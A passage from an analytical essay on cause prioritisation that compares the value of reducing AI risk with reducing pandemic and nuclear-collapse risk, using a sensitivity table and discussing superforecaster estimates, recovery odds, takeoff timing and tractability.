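The illustrative case also shows which question matters most. The next table starts with the same risks and an *n* of 10%, and assumes that the other dangers last all century. Each row changes one number. The last two columns divide the good done by halving the AI risk by the good done by halving each of the other risks, so a figure below 1 means that halving the other risk does more good.

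| Change to the starting case | AI compared with pandemics | AI compared with nuclear collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 22 |
| AI risk of 0.38% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| AI risk of 50% | 32 | 200 |
| Pandemic risk of 0.01% | 1,100 | 22 |
| *n* of 5% | 3.6 | 44 |
| *n* of 50% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Takeoff settles the other dangers in 30 years | 12 | 73 |
| Takeoff settles the other dangers in 2 years | 180 | 1,100 |

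AI would lose first place only if its risk were much lower. Even if recovery were impossible, halving the AI risk would do about twice as much good as halving the chance of a nuclear collapse. An early takeoff would increase AI's lead. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord as saying that estimates of total risk are very sensitive to the top few risks, which are among the least well understood. The ranking is also very sensitive to those risks.

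The 0.38% in the second row is the superforecasters' estimate, but they would not accept the rest of that row, because they put the risk from engineered pathogens at only 0.01%. With both their figures, AI is 38 times as valuable to work on as pandemics. Preventing a nuclear collapse is slightly more valuable than either, but only if a 5% chance of collapse is realistic, and many nuclear wars that killed a tenth of humanity would not cause one.

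The odds of recovery matter most to someone choosing between pandemics and nuclear war. In the starting case, nuclear collapse overtakes pandemics when *n* exceeds 60%, but with the superforecasters' pandemic figure, the threshold is only 0.2%. For someone who has already decided to work on AI, the date of the takeoff matters more, because it determines whether they have time to train, write a book or build an organisation.

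A better estimate of tractability could matter as much as any of these answers. In the starting case, pandemics overtake AI if the same money removes four times as large a fraction of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk. That factor of four is small compared with the factor of 26 between Ord's estimate of the AI risk and the superforecasters', and researchers have put far less effort into estimating tractability.
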